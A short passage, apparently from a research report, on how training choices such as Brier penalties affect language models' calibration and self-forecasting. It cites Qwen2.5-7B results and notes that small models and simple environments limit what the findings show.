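A model keeps what it learns in training until someone trains it again, whereas the effects of lessons for people may fade. A developer who adds a Brier penalty at one stage and then returns to right-or-wrong rewards may lose much of the benefit, since those rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error on unfamiliar questions from 0.40 to 0.46. A prompt has to be repeated in every session, and the record of failed contracts that made some models more selective would be lost when the conversation ends.

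Most of these training results come from models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the agents that companies now use for long projects. The environments are also simple, with boxes to push and rooms described in text. Lin and colleagues came closest to real work when they trained Qwen2.5-7B to forecast its token use on software repairs. After training, the model answered in the required format only 53% of the time and produced no ranges that could be scored. A model this small can complete few such repairs, so it had little success to learn from, and a stronger agent might do much better with the same training.
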